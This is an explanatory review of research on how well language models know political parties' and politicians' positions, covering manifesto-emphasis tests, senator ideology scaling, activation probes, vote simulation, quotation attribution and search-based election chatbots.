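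The researchers asked seven models about each issue in two ways. For a placement, the model rated how much emphasis one named party put on the issue, choosing from under 1% of the manifesto, 1–5%, 5–10%, or over 10%. For a comparison, it named which of a country's four parties emphasised the issue most and which least. The researchers asked each question in a separate conversation and gave the models no documents. The table leaves out one of the ten issues, "economic goals", because the coders use that category only for statements that fit nowhere more specific, so a party with a detailed economic programme scores low on it.

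| Task | Models' accuracy | Best constant answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% | +35.9 |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% | +20.5 |
| Place one party at the right level | 22.4% | 37.9% | −15.5 |
| Place one party within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% | −21.9 |

A score means little without its baseline, as the first and last rows show. Their accuracies are nearly the same, 58.1% and 58.8%, but the first is more than twice what a constant answer would score on the same task, while the last is well below its constant-answer baseline. Naming the same party every time rarely works because the leading party changes from issue to issue. Always answering with one fixed level, such as "1–5%", works well under the lenient rule because most parties are at or next to that level.

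Refusals do not explain the models' low accuracy. The models declined to make 13.8% of the placements, and each refusal counted as a miss. Of the placements they made, about 26% were right, which is still below 37.9%.

Most of the refusals came from Claude Sonnet, which declined 54% of its placements, while no other model declined more than about 15%. Claude was also the most accurate when it did answer. It placed 15 of 33 parties (45%) at exactly the right level and missed by more than one level only twice. DeepSeek-V3, which answered nearly everything, was exactly right 28% of the time. Claude's refusals thus seem to have removed more bad answers than good ones, although 33 answers is a small sample and they may have been the easier ones.

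When models assigned the wrong level, it was usually too high. They put parties in the top two levels 72.2% of the time, when only 33.7% belonged there, and seldom used the lowest level, even though it was the most common correct answer. The levels still partly preserved the order of the parties. Attia and Chudziak ranked each country's parties by the levels a model had assigned. Only about a quarter of those levels were correct, but the top party was correct in 52.8% of the 36 cases that produced a single leader. When asked directly for the top party, models were correct in 60.0% of the same cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

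Placement accuracy rose to 95.6% when the prompt included the correct levels, so the models could use the scale when they had the facts. They most likely failed without the levels because they lacked that knowledge. Attia and Chudziak suggest that models learn the order because articles often describe one party as caring more about welfare than another but rarely give percentages. They acknowledge that their experiment doesn't rule out that a model has a rough sense of the emphasis but can't convert it into one of four levels.

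The researchers also found that results can depend on how a tester reads the models' answers. They compared each model's choice of leading party with the order implied by its placements. The two agreed in 86.2% of cases when the models ended each reply with a labelled verdict, but in only 58.0% when the researchers extracted verdicts from ordinary prose with a simple search for phrases and names. In about a quarter of replies, the search returned the same party as both the most and the least committed, so the search caused much of the apparent contradiction.

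These prompts covered only two countries and were all in English, so models might do better in Japanese or Korean. Even so, the gap between comparing parties and placing them individually is large enough to affect how people interpret tests of political knowledge, because a model that misjudges how strongly a party stresses an issue may be able to identify which party stresses it most.

### Are the questions too detailed?

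A similar doubt applies to the German questionnaires. A model may have learned that the Greens put climate protection ahead of economic growth, but not how they responded to the statement "Air traffic is to be taxed more". If people mainly want to know what a party broadly stands for, a test of dozens of specific statements could understate what models know.

One version of this objection is that the "neutral" option causes the errors, since a hesitant yes can be hard to tell from a neutral reply. In MÖVE, missed neutral positions can explain only some of the errors. The best models got 32.9% of positions wrong, and only 12.8% of all positions were neutral. Even if the models missed every neutral position, their remaining errors, at least 20.1% of all positions, were on statements where the party had taken a side. They therefore missed at least 23% of the positions on those statements.

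Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, ran a much coarser test. They took 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election and gave Gemini 3 Flash each person's views on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate policy, along with how much each issue mattered to that person. Gemini then had to recommend a party. The researchers compared its choice with that of a simple formula based on the Chapel Hill experts' placements of seven parties. For each party $j$ the formula adds up the distances to the voter:

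$$D_j = \sum_i w_i \, |x_i - z_{ij}|$$

Here $x_i$ is the voter's position on issue $i$, $z_{ij}$ is the party's position and $w_i$ is the importance of the issue to the voter. The party with the smallest total is the best match. Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of voters, while picking one of seven parties at random would agree about 14% of the time. Most of its mismatches were between parties on the same side of politics, left or right. The exception was a sizeable group of voters whom the formula matched with the SPD but Gemini matched with the CDU/CSU. Models also had difficulty with these two parties in GermanPartiesQA.

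The objection is partly right, because models reproduce the broad layout of German politics better than their questionnaire scores suggest. Attia and Chudziak cite a study with a similar result, in which models given only party names placed the parties close to where expert surveys put them but agreed least with manifesto coding. However, a coarser test is also easier to pass by guessing. In Japan and South Korea, allowing an error of one level raised the models' placement score by 36 points and the score for always giving the same answer by 43.

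A model that knows the order of the parties but not their exact positions can also give wrong advice when two parties are close together. Suppose a voter stands at 9 on an immigration scale where 11 is the most restrictive, and experts put the CDU/CSU at 8 and the AfD at 11. On that issue alone, the CDU/CSU is closer to the voter, at 1 point away compared with 2 for the AfD. A model that puts the CDU/CSU at 6 and the AfD at 11 has the order right but will recommend the AfD. Atkinson and Saproza give this kind of mistake as one possible reason why Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of the voters, while the formula recommended it to about 19%. Gemini may also have weighed the issues differently, or favoured a party that features heavily in its training text.

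## What models know about individual politicians

As the GENIUS Act example showed, a model may answer correctly about a politician by guessing from their party, without knowing what they said or did. It may also guess from reputation, as people do when they assume that Bernie Sanders, being very left-wing, takes the most left-wing view on every issue. These guesses fail when politicians break with their party or depart from their own usual positions.

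### Why dissenters are the sharpest test

Suppose a model recalls a senator's vote with probability $k$, and otherwise guesses that the senator voted with most of the party. For senators who did vote with their party, recalling and guessing give the same answer, so the model is always right, whatever $k$ is. For dissenters the guess is always wrong, so the model's accuracy on them is exactly $k$. If dissenters make up a share $d$ of the senators in the test, the overall accuracy is

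$$1 - d(1 - k)$$

Two of the 52 Republicans who voted on the GENIUS Act, Hawley and Paul, dissented, so $d$ is about 0.04. A model that recalls no votes and assumes every senator followed the party scores 96%. Recalling half the votes raises that score only to 98%, but it raises expected accuracy on Hawley and Paul from zero to a half. Two senators are too few to measure that accuracy reliably, so a test would need dissents from many bills.

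The Democrats are more informative on this bill. They and the independents who caucus with them cast 18 votes for it and 28 against, so guessing that each of them voted against it is right only 61% of the time.

A test also has to penalize models that predict dissent too often. One way is to average a model's accuracy on dissenters with its accuracy on colleagues who kept to the party line. A model that always guesses the party line then scores 50%, as does one that always guesses dissent.

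Guessing from a politician's reputation is harder to rule out. Paul is well known for opposing bills that his party supports, so a model could guess that he voted no without knowing anything about his view of stablecoins. Correct answers are the strongest evidence of knowledge when the position fits neither the politician's party nor their general image.

### Which of two senators is more liberal?

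Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, asked ChatGPT-3.5 to compare US senators two at a time. They wanted a new way to measure senators' positions, but their results also show what the model, now several generations old, had learned about them. They gave it each pair's names, parties and states and asked which senator was more liberal, based on past voting records and statements. If both were Republicans, they asked who was more conservative, because ChatGPT often replied that neither was liberal. The 102 people who served in the Senate of 2019–2021 make 5,151 pairs, and the researchers ran each pair three times. Asking for a ranking of the whole Senate at once worked badly because ChatGPT would leave senators out, change the order between attempts or refuse.

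To turn the answers into a scale, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that rates players by who beats whom. Each senator $i$ gets a score $\lambda_i$, and the difference between two scores gives the logarithm of the odds that one senator "beats" the other:

$$\log \frac{\Pr(i \text{ beats } j)}{\Pr(j \text{ beats } i)} = \lambda_i - \lambda_j$$

One senator beats another when ChatGPT picks the first as the more conservative of the two. Suppose it picks senator A over senator B in three comparisons out of four, and B over C in three out of four. The odds are 3 to 1 each time, so A's score is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ above B's, and B's is 1.1 above C's. A is therefore 2.2 above C, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The method predicts that ChatGPT would pick A over C nine times in ten, even if it was never asked to compare them. With all 5,151 pairs, the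 method looks for the scores that best fit the answers overall. A tie counts as half a win for each senator.

Wu and colleagues compared the result with DW-NOMINATE, the most widely used measure of how liberal or conservative members of Congress are. It is based only on their recorded votes and runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match.

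Much of that figure reflects the gap between the parties, and the prompts stated each senator's party. A model that had learned only that Republicans are more conservative than Democrats would also get a high overall correlation, but its correlation within each party would be about zero. ChatGPT's scores had a correlation of 0.838 with DW-NOMINATE among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. So the model had learned something about individual senators, and its scores matched voting records more closely for Democrats.

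In *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, O'Hagan and Schein (2023) asked GPT-3.5 directly for an ideology score for each senator. The scores closely matched existing measures, including ones based on campaign donations or the words in senators' speeches and tweets, although O'Hagan and Schein had started the project to prove to a colleague that the approach was a terrible idea.

DW-NOMINATE scores are public, so ChatGPT might simply have memorised them. Wu and colleagues concede that its training text covered the measure, since ChatGPT could define it when asked. But they argue against memorisation because ChatGPT's order differs from the published one in ways that make sense. It put Joe Manchin, a Democrat who opposes abortion, to the right of Susan Collins, a Republican who supports abortion rights, whereas in DW-NOMINATE no Democratic senator is to the right of any Republican. It also put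 Sanders furthest left, while DW-NOMINATE puts him nearer the centre because he sometimes votes against the Democrats.

The largest differences were mostly among Republicans:

| Senator | Rank by votes (1 = most conservative) | Rank by ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mitch McConnell | 38 | 2 |
| Lindsey Graham | 45 | 11 |
| Chuck Grassley | 48 | 8 |

Wu and colleagues attribute these differences to the senators' public stances on Donald Trump and his nominees. ChatGPT's scores also had a correlation of 0.941 with the views of 1,110 political activists who had compared senators in the same way for a 2021 survey. Adding DW-NOMINATE to ChatGPT's scores did not significantly improve predictions of the activists' views.

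The argument against memorisation is convincing, but it also means that ChatGPT's answers followed politicians' reputations where those differed from their votes, even though the prompt was about voting records. Reputation is a reasonable guide to how conservative a politician is, but a poor one to how they voted on a particular bill.

The scale also consists entirely of comparisons. Attia and Chudziak found that models could often name the party that stressed an issue most but did badly at placing a single party. If the same holds for individual politicians, a model could put Collins to the left of Ted Cruz every time and still misreport what either had said about a particular bill.

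### Senators who differ from their party on guns and abortion

Wu and colleagues repeated the exercise with two narrower questions, asking which senator in a pair was more likely to support gun control and which was more pro-choice (or more pro-life, if both were Republicans). These questions come closer to testing recall, because several senators hold views on these issues that differ from what their party and general image would suggest.

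ChatGPT's answers made Sanders the most liberal senator overall but put him only in the middle of the Democrats on guns. He has been cautious about gun control and comes from Vermont, which has a strong hunting tradition. The answers put Mark Kelly near the centre of the Senate overall but among the strongest supporters of gun control, which he has campaigned for since a gunman tried to kill his wife, the former congresswoman Gabby Giffords. Pat Toomey, who has supported background checks, ranked as the Republican most in favour of gun control. On abortion, the answers put Collins and Lisa Murkowski among the Democrats, and set Manchin and Bob Casey, who both describe themselves as pro-life, apart from the rest of their party.

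A model that was guessing from party or from a general left–right position would have got these senators wrong. The gun scores also helped to predict which Republican senators would vote for the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, a 2022 gun control law that every Democratic senator and 15 Republicans voted for. They did so even after the researchers had taken DW-NOMINATE into account. ChatGPT's training text ended in September 2021, so the model can't have read about those votes and had most likely already learned something about where individual Republicans stood on guns.

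These are some of the most famous disagreements in the Senate. Wu and colleagues cite them as signs that the scale is sensible, but they did not list every dissenter in advance and count how many ChatGPT got right. Among Republicans, the gun scores explained only about 21% of the variation in senators' grades from the National Rifle Association, the main gun-rights lobby, though DW-NOMINATE explained almost none. A newer model would probably do better. The 2023 results show that even an old model could take account of well-known dissents, but they are little evidence about obscure ones.

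### What a name sets off inside a model

Researchers can also look for a politician's views in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, did this with three small open models. They asked each model to write a statement by a named member of the 2019–2021 Congress, without giving the member's party or state, and recorded its activations just before it began the statement.

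The researchers looked at the model's attention heads, components that combine information from different parts of the text. One of the models, Llama-2-7b-chat, has 1,024 of them. For each head they trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of that head's activations:

$$\hat{y} = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \dots + \theta_n x_n$$

Here the $x$ values are the activations, and training chooses the weights $\theta$ so that $\hat{y}$ comes close to the lawmakers' DW-NOMINATE scores. The researchers trained each probe on half of the 552 lawmakers and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. For the best head in each model, the rank correlation between predicted and real scores was about 0.85. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, the correlation fell to around 0.15.

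Party could account for much of this result. Suppose half the lawmakers belong to each party and every Democrat votes to the left of every Republican, which is close to the truth. A probe that detected only party, giving all Democrats one value and all Republicans another, would reach a rank correlation of $\sqrt{3}/2$, or about 0.87. If its values also varied at random within each party, it would reach 0.75. The observed 0.85 lies between these figures, so it doesn't show how much the models encoded about individuals beyond their party.

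Kim and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the scores by applying the probes trained on lawmakers, without retraining, to prompts about 400 news outlets such as Fox News. News outlets have no DW-NOMINATE scores, yet the probes' predictions correlated with human ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80. The probes had therefore found a general left–right direction in the activations. When the researchers shifted a model's activations along that direction while it was writing an essay, the essay became more liberal or more conservative.

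This suggests that a model with nothing stored about a senator's view of a bill could still guess it from the senator's place on the left–right line. But that place may not influence the model's output on every task. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang pushed a model along the same kind of direction and tested it on several political tasks. According to Nourji's summary in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2026), the direction carried over to detecting political bias but not to simulating voters' preferences.

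Nourji repeated the original experiment on newer models and added a control in which the prompt asked the model to write the politician's name backwards instead of writing a political statement. The best heads still gave correlations of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the political prompt. Nourji concludes that part of the signal comes from what the model associates with the person, such as party and public reputation. *C-QUERI* (2025), a collection of questions from congressional hearings, also suggests that names reveal party. A program that guessed the questioner's party from the text was right 59% of the time, and 92% when the text included speakers' names.

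The signal was much weaker for members of the 1999–2004 European Parliament, for whom Nourji's best heads reached only 0.42 to 0.67. The age of the data can't be the main reason, because the results for members of the US Congress from the same years were 0.80 to 0.87. Nourji suggests that members of the European Parliament appear less often in English text, that much of what people write about them is in other languages, and that European politics may not fit an American left–right scale, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

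### Predicting votes from a name

In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier measured directly how much a politician's name helps a model predict their votes. They collected 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 proposals in 2024, and told models to take on each member's identity and vote. The prompts also contained speeches from the debates, with the names of politicians and parties removed, so that the model knew what the proposal was about. According to its developer, the main model's training text ended before the first of these votes, so the study tests whether a model can predict how politicians will vote rather than recall how they voted.

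Members voted "for" about 77% of the time, so a model could be right that often by always answering "for". The researchers used the weighted F1 score, which rates a model separately on "for", "against" and "abstain" and then averages the three ratings, giving common votes more weight. Always answering "for" scores 0.666 on this measure, because it earns nothing for "against" and "abstain".

| What the prompt said about the member | Weighted F1 score |
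|---|---|
| Nothing (always answer "for") | 0.666 |
| Name only | 0.681 |
| Name and European political group | 0.718 |
| Name and national party | 0.722 |
| Name and all six other details, including age and country | 0.728 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, a name alone raised the score by 0.015, and adding the national party raised it by another 0.041. The remaining details made almost no difference. A version with 70 billion parameters scored 0.793 with the full description. The researchers did not test that version on names alone, which might help it more than they helped the smaller model.

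The small model also wrote out its reasoning before it voted. Given only a member's name, it mentioned the correct political group at least once for 150 of 653 members, or 23%. This measure is lenient because the model had dozens of chances to mention the group for most members. But it wasn't told to name the group, so the count may miss members whose group it could have named. Even for those 150 members, the full description improved its predictions.

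The large model also predicted dissent poorly. It correctly predicted the majority position of a political group 86% of the time. It nearly always did so for the centre-left and progressive groups, and most of its remaining errors concerned members who had voted against their group. Its predicted votes varied within national parties almost as much as the real votes did, but this doesn't show that it identified which members would dissent.

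The written reasoning could also mislead a reader. Kreutner and colleagues found plausible arguments that used true details from a politician's life to support a position the politician had not taken. Voters would find it hard to spot this error in a chatbot's answer, because the details they might check would be correct.

Work on Switzerland also suggests that a party's image can distort where a model places its members. In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026), a model placed Green members of parliament further left than their votes did. The paper attributes this to the party's reputation for standing to the left of the Social Democrats and working with communist parties. The model also captured differences among the Social Democrats less well than differences within other parties.

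Even when a model is given information about each politician, it may simulate some parties' politicians more accurately than others'. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulated Swiss lawmakers using knowledge graphs (networks of facts) covering 2003 to 2023. It then compared the simulated lawmakers' ratings of later proposals with ratings drawn from the real lawmakers' speeches on them. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the right-wing SVP. One explanation it offers is that conservatives' views are more varied, which gives the simulation more mixed evidence.

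### Who said this?

A user may also ask a model who a quotation comes from. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on this with AttriBench, a set of short quotations from several thousand public figures. These are not mainly politicians, so the results are only a rough guide to how models attribute political quotations.

On the main set of 7,964 quotations, even the best models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the right author only about 25–27% of the time. GPT-5.1 gave no name for about 13% of the quotations, so it named the wrong person for about 60%. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning wherever they could. That probably lowered the scores, because models recall more when they can think before answering, especially when they are given the words and asked for the name.

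Accuracy rose with the author's fame, which the researchers estimated from the number of Google results for the name. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about ten percentage points more accurate for white men than for white women, Black men or Black women, even though the researchers had matched the authors in the main set so that the four groups were equally famous on average. The researchers also searched for each author's name together with the exact quotation and found a similar number of results for all four groups, so the gap is unlikely to come from differences in how often web pages pair the name with the words.

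Berman and colleagues also asked the models to summarise the context of each quotation without asking who wrote it. GPT-5.1 named the right author in 13.0% of these answers, half as often as when asked directly. A user who pastes in a politician's remark and asks what it was about may therefore not learn who said it, even when the model could have identified the speaker. Leaving out the name is not always a mistake, particularly as the instructions limited answers to one sentence.

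Naming the right speaker doesn't prove that a model recalls the quotation either. Berman and colleagues point out that a model may choose an author because the quotation sounds like something that person would say. Such a model would credit an angry sentence about billionaires to Sanders, whoever had said it. It would have the most trouble with quotations in which politicians say something out of character, which are often the ones people most want to check.

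### Candidates with little coverage

Senators are among the most written-about politicians in the world, while a first-time city council candidate may have only a campaign page and a few lines in a local newspaper. The weak results for members of the European Parliament suggest that a model would recall very little about such a candidate. Wu and colleagues warned that models may lack enough information even about some members of a national parliament, and suggested giving the model the politicians' own texts to compare instead.

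Guessing a city council candidate's positions is also harder because many American cities hold council elections without party labels on the ballot, so a model may have no party to infer them from. If it answers anyway, it has to rely on whatever else the question contains, such as the city's name or how the user describes the candidate.

The candidates' own smartvote responses would make a good answer key for testing what a model knows about little-known Swiss politicians. A tester could pick two candidates from the same party who gave opposite answers to the same question, and ask the model about each in a separate conversation. A model that relied only on party would give the same answer both times and be right about only one candidate.

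## What web search changes

With web search, a chatbot can read the campaign page, if there is one, of a first-time council candidate who hardly appears in the model's training text. It can also find a vote that took place after the training cutoff. The accuracy of its answer then depends on which pages it finds and how it uses them.

### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot with search whether Thune supports the GENIUS Act. The model writes a search query, such as "Thune GENIUS Act vote", a search engine returns a list of pages, and the system opens some of them. Many systems then cut long pages into passages and keep only the ones closest to the question. To measure closeness, they turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. For a question with embedding $q$ and a passage with embedding $d$, a common measure is the cosine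 of the angle between the two:

$$\text{similarity}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

The system puts the highest-scoring passages into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from there.

The system can lose Thune's position at any of these steps. A query containing the word "vote" may turn up reports of the failed vote in May rather than the bill's passage in June. If a newspaper blocks AI companies' crawlers, the system may be unable to open its article. Thune explained his vote right after casting it, so a passage that ends with the list of votes shows that he voted no but not why. The similarity score helps little because it mostly reflects topic, and "Thune backed the bill" has the same topic as "Thune blocked the bill". Even when the model gets the right passage, it may misread it or fill a gap from its weights.

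The pages a search returns also change from day to day. Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *VoteGEO-Bench*, examined Google results for questions about US candidates' positions on seven days between July and November 2024, and only 4% of the pages appeared on all seven. They also tested whether a campaign could influence a chatbot's answers by rewriting a page it reads. When they had a model rewrite the page to promote a candidate or party, the chatbot's answer often gave that candidate or party more space. Clearer organisation and stronger arguments worked better than added quotations and statistics. The measure also counted unfavourable mentions, so more space did not necessarily mean more favourable coverage.

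### Two German election tools

Shortly before Germany's federal election of February 2025, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, tested two chatbots built to answer questions from party manifestos. One, wahl.chat, used OpenAI's GPT-4o and could also search the web. The other, WAHLWEISE, used Meta's Llama. The researchers asked each chatbot where five parties stood on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements. They asked about each party and statement twice, once offering "neutral" as an option and once asking only whether the party agreed. They then compared each chatbot's 380 answers with the parties' official replies.

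wahl.chat's answers differed from the official replies in 25% of cases, and WAHLWEISE's in 54%. Peters and colleagues cite this result as "deviations of 25–54%", but the two numbers are the results for these two tools, not a range across many chatbots. Both figures count serious and minor errors together. In 5.5% of cases, or 21 answers, wahl.chat reported the opposite of the party's position. In the other 19.5%, it gave a neutral position where the party had taken a side, or the reverse.

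For WAHLWEISE, the researchers counted refusals and replies about missing context as neutral, so the 54% includes questions it didn't answer. Its match rate of 46% is still poor, since always answering "agree" scores 47.5% on MÖVE's larger set of party positions. WAHLWEISE's answers also depended heavily on whether the question offered a neutral option. For 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement, it reported "agree" or "neutral" with that option and "disagree" without it.

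Some errors came from inferring a party's position from its related policies. The FDP had agreed that new heating systems should still be able to run entirely on fossil fuels, but wahl.chat inferred from the party's support for climate-friendly technology and carbon trading that it might be opposed. Other errors contradicted the documents. WAHLWEISE answered that the SPD had no clear position on military aid to Ukraine, or that it opposed the aid, although the party's manifesto explicitly supported it. The tool may not have retrieved the passage, or may have retrieved it without using it.

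Manifestos do not cover every Wahl-O-Mat statement, so some of the scoring is harsh. wahl.chat once inferred that the Greens were probably against ending the EU's higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Two days later it answered that its documents contained no explicit position. The second answer counts as an error if the Greens took a side in the Wahl-O-Mat, even if it describes the documents correctly.

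wahl.chat scored 75%, compared with 62% for GPT-4o answering from memory in MÖVE. But MÖVE includes many small parties, so the difference does not measure how much the documents helped. Within about a week of finishing the main tests, Dormuth and colleagues could no longer reproduce all of their results, particularly those for wahl.chat.

### When documents are missing, vague or contradictory

Errors in tools like these can come from the search or from the way the model reads what it finds. In *Polistemics*, Peters and colleagues tested only the reading, by giving GPT-5.4, Claude and Qwen the documents directly. Each passage was based on a party's own explanation of its questionnaire reply and opened by clearly stating the party's position. They altered the documents in five ways. Three other language models checked each answer with yes-or-no questions, such as whether it captured the position,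 added unsupported claims or sounded too certain. No person validated these checks. The table shows the average scores for Germany.

| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| A clear statement of the party's position | 97% |
| The clear statement among four similar but irrelevant passages | within 1 point of 97% |
| A different party's position in place of the real one | within 1 point of 97% |
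| No statement of the position | 86% |
| A vague statement | 85% |
| The clear statement and a conflicting one | 80% |

When the statement was vague, the models acknowledged the limits of the evidence only 61% of the time, and about a quarter of the answers added unsupported claims. When two statements conflicted, Claude mentioned both without fully covering either. GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted the first statement in the German test, but not in a Dutch version. The first statement tended to be the party's real position, so the two models may have favoured it because it matched their prior knowledge rather than because it came first.

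Articles about a politician normally conflict when the politician has changed position, as Ted Cruz did on the ban on state AI laws. A chatbot that relies on only one of two conflicting articles about Cruz will misreport his record, even if both are accurate.

The model also scored high when its documents swapped positions, giving a party the views of another party far from it on the political spectrum. It could score well by repeating these false positions, because the test measures faithfulness to the documents. A chatbot that follows its documents this closely will also repeat to voters the errors on the pages it finds.

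### Voting advice in Japan

With live search, a chatbot's choice of pages becomes a problem again. Miyazaki and Hall (2026) studied this problem in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, using tests from the week before Japan's lower-house election on 8 February 2026. They told five models to search the web and recommend one of eleven parties to an invented voter. Each voter had a gender, one of eleven regions and an urban or rural home. Nearly all also had a left- or right-leaning view on one of twelve issues, and the rest, a control group, gave no view. Each model received all 1,100 combinations every day. Four models ran for seven days and one for five, for a total of 36,300 profiles.

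Left-leaning views made all five models more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party. Opposition to amending the constitution, for example, raised the chance by 37 to 98 percentage points over the control group, depending on the model. Two other parties, Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democrats, hold equally left-leaning positions on this issue, so policy alone does not explain why the models recommended the Communists instead. Four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern in March.

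Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which sources the models could read. The Communist Party's website is free and includes a party newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, while major Japanese newspapers have put up barriers to AI crawlers. The party's site was among the five most-cited for four of the models. The fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost never showed its links. Party websites were the most common type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers. Zhang and Xiao sorted the citations from the same experiment in their own way and found that 25–44% led to party-owned, candidate-owned or self-published sites. At most 3% led to independent institutions such as government agencies.

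This explanation fits the evidence only in part. Two of the models were versions of Grok 4.1 Fast that differed only in their sources. One searched the web, and the other searched both the web and X. Both relied mainly on national newspapers, especially *Nikkei*, yet the version with X produced the 98-point swing to the Communists. Evidently the barriers did not keep every model away from the newspapers, and citing more journalism did not weaken the pattern. Adding X changed no party's overall share of recommendations by more than two points. Sources may well contribute to the pattern, but we cannot separate their effect from what the models learned in training from the citations alone.

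This does not seem to be a general preference for far-left parties. With German voters, Atkinson and Saproza found that Gemini 3 Flash hardly ever recommended the Left or the BSW, a newer party that is also economically left-wing. Recommending a party is also different from reporting its positions, since a model could describe all eleven Japanese parties correctly and still choose the same one for every left-leaning voter.

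### Chatbots before the 2026 US midterms

The clearest results from before the November 2026 US midterms concern voting logistics, such as which offices are on the ballot and who is running, rather than what the candidates stand for. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* in the *Washington Post*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write over 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

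*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the chatbots did not say which congressional district the address was in 48% of the time, and that they were wrong in 22% of the cases where they did. The 48% is a rate of missing answers, although the article's subheading calls it an error rate. The figures imply that about 11% of all answers gave the wrong district and 41% the right one.

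Many of the errors in the guides came from websites that appeared to be partly AI-written. OpenAI and Anthropic had promoted partnerships to supply their chatbots with trusted election information, but Schaul and Duncan found that these did not prevent significant errors. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* describes a separate test in which ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

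None of these percentages measures how often a guide that lists the right candidates misreports their positions. In a broader test, the firm Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The same test's 90% failure rate on elections also counts bias and poor choice of sources. Neither figure separates mistakes about candidates' positions from other mistakes.

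Estimates of how many people use chatbots this way vary widely. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information, while Wilkins cites a Pew Research Center survey that puts the figure at 8% of voters.

### When a claim loses its speaker

A chatbot can find the right page and still mislead readers by leaving out who made a claim. Suppose a senator argues that the GENIUS Act will protect consumers. If the chatbot writes "the act will protect consumers" instead of "the senator says the act will protect consumers," it presents the senator's stated position as a fact. The attribution is easy to drop in a summary because the sentence still reads well without it.

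One of the five impartiality checks in *Polistemics* is whether an answer states a party's views as fact. The models passed 98% of the impartiality checks, so the failure rates of the five checks add up to about 10 points. The most common failure was softening a party's language, so stating a party's views as fact can account for at most half of that total, or about 5% of answers. But every question in the test asked where a named party stood, which encourages the model to mention the party in its answer. When someone asks whether the GENIUS Act protects consumers, the question doesn't mention a party, and the chatbot may build its answer from politicians' claims without naming them.

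The softening also matters because it can make a position seem milder than it is. It was greatest for the AfD and decreased when the researchers replaced the parties' names with labels such as "Party A". The judging models disagreed more about softening than about the other impartiality checks, so the comparison between parties is more reliable than the exact rates.

A model can also mistake a party's public relations for news. Miyazaki and Hall asked four models to label 30 web pages as news or public relations, 100 times each with search on and off. The models almost always recognised newspapers and broadcasters, but they labelled some party pages as news. *Akahata*, the Communist Party's newspaper, is a borderline case because it publishes articles and signed editorials like an ordinary newspaper. If a chatbot treats it as independent, a reader may mistake the party's account of a rival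 for a journalist's.

A claim can be correctly attributed to a politician and still be false. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall (2026) reports asking GPT-5.4 about a congressional primary in Florida and getting a tidy summary of the candidates' own claims, with no check against their voting records or donors. Hall, who discloses paid advisory work for Forum AI and Meta, wants chatbots to make those checks. If a user wants only a candidate's stated position, "he says he cares about affordability" is a sufficient answer, but his campaign page doesn't show that he does.

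### Choosing the documents in advance

If poor pages cause many of these errors, a collection of good documents should help. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They asked 15 models to predict the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had given more than 6,000 claims on its six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models by macro F1, which averages a model's scores on each of the six ratings, with 1 as a perfect score.

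Standard models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 without documents. Built-in web search raised scores only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles are online. The researchers then built a database of about 24,000 summaries of those articles and gave the models the few most similar to each claim. With these summaries, GPT-4o scored as high as 0.90.

The comparison favours the curated documents, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. Once the system found the right summary, the model only had to copy the rating, much as the models in Attia and Chudziak's study did when the prompt contained the correct levels. The result is still useful evidence about search, because the verdicts were also on the open web, and the models used them far better when a small, relevant database supplied them. The search models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

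Checking whether a claim is true is also a different task from reporting a politician's position. PolitiFact's "Flip-o-meter" is closer to the second task because it rates whether politicians have changed position, but DeVerna and colleagues excluded its 298 items.

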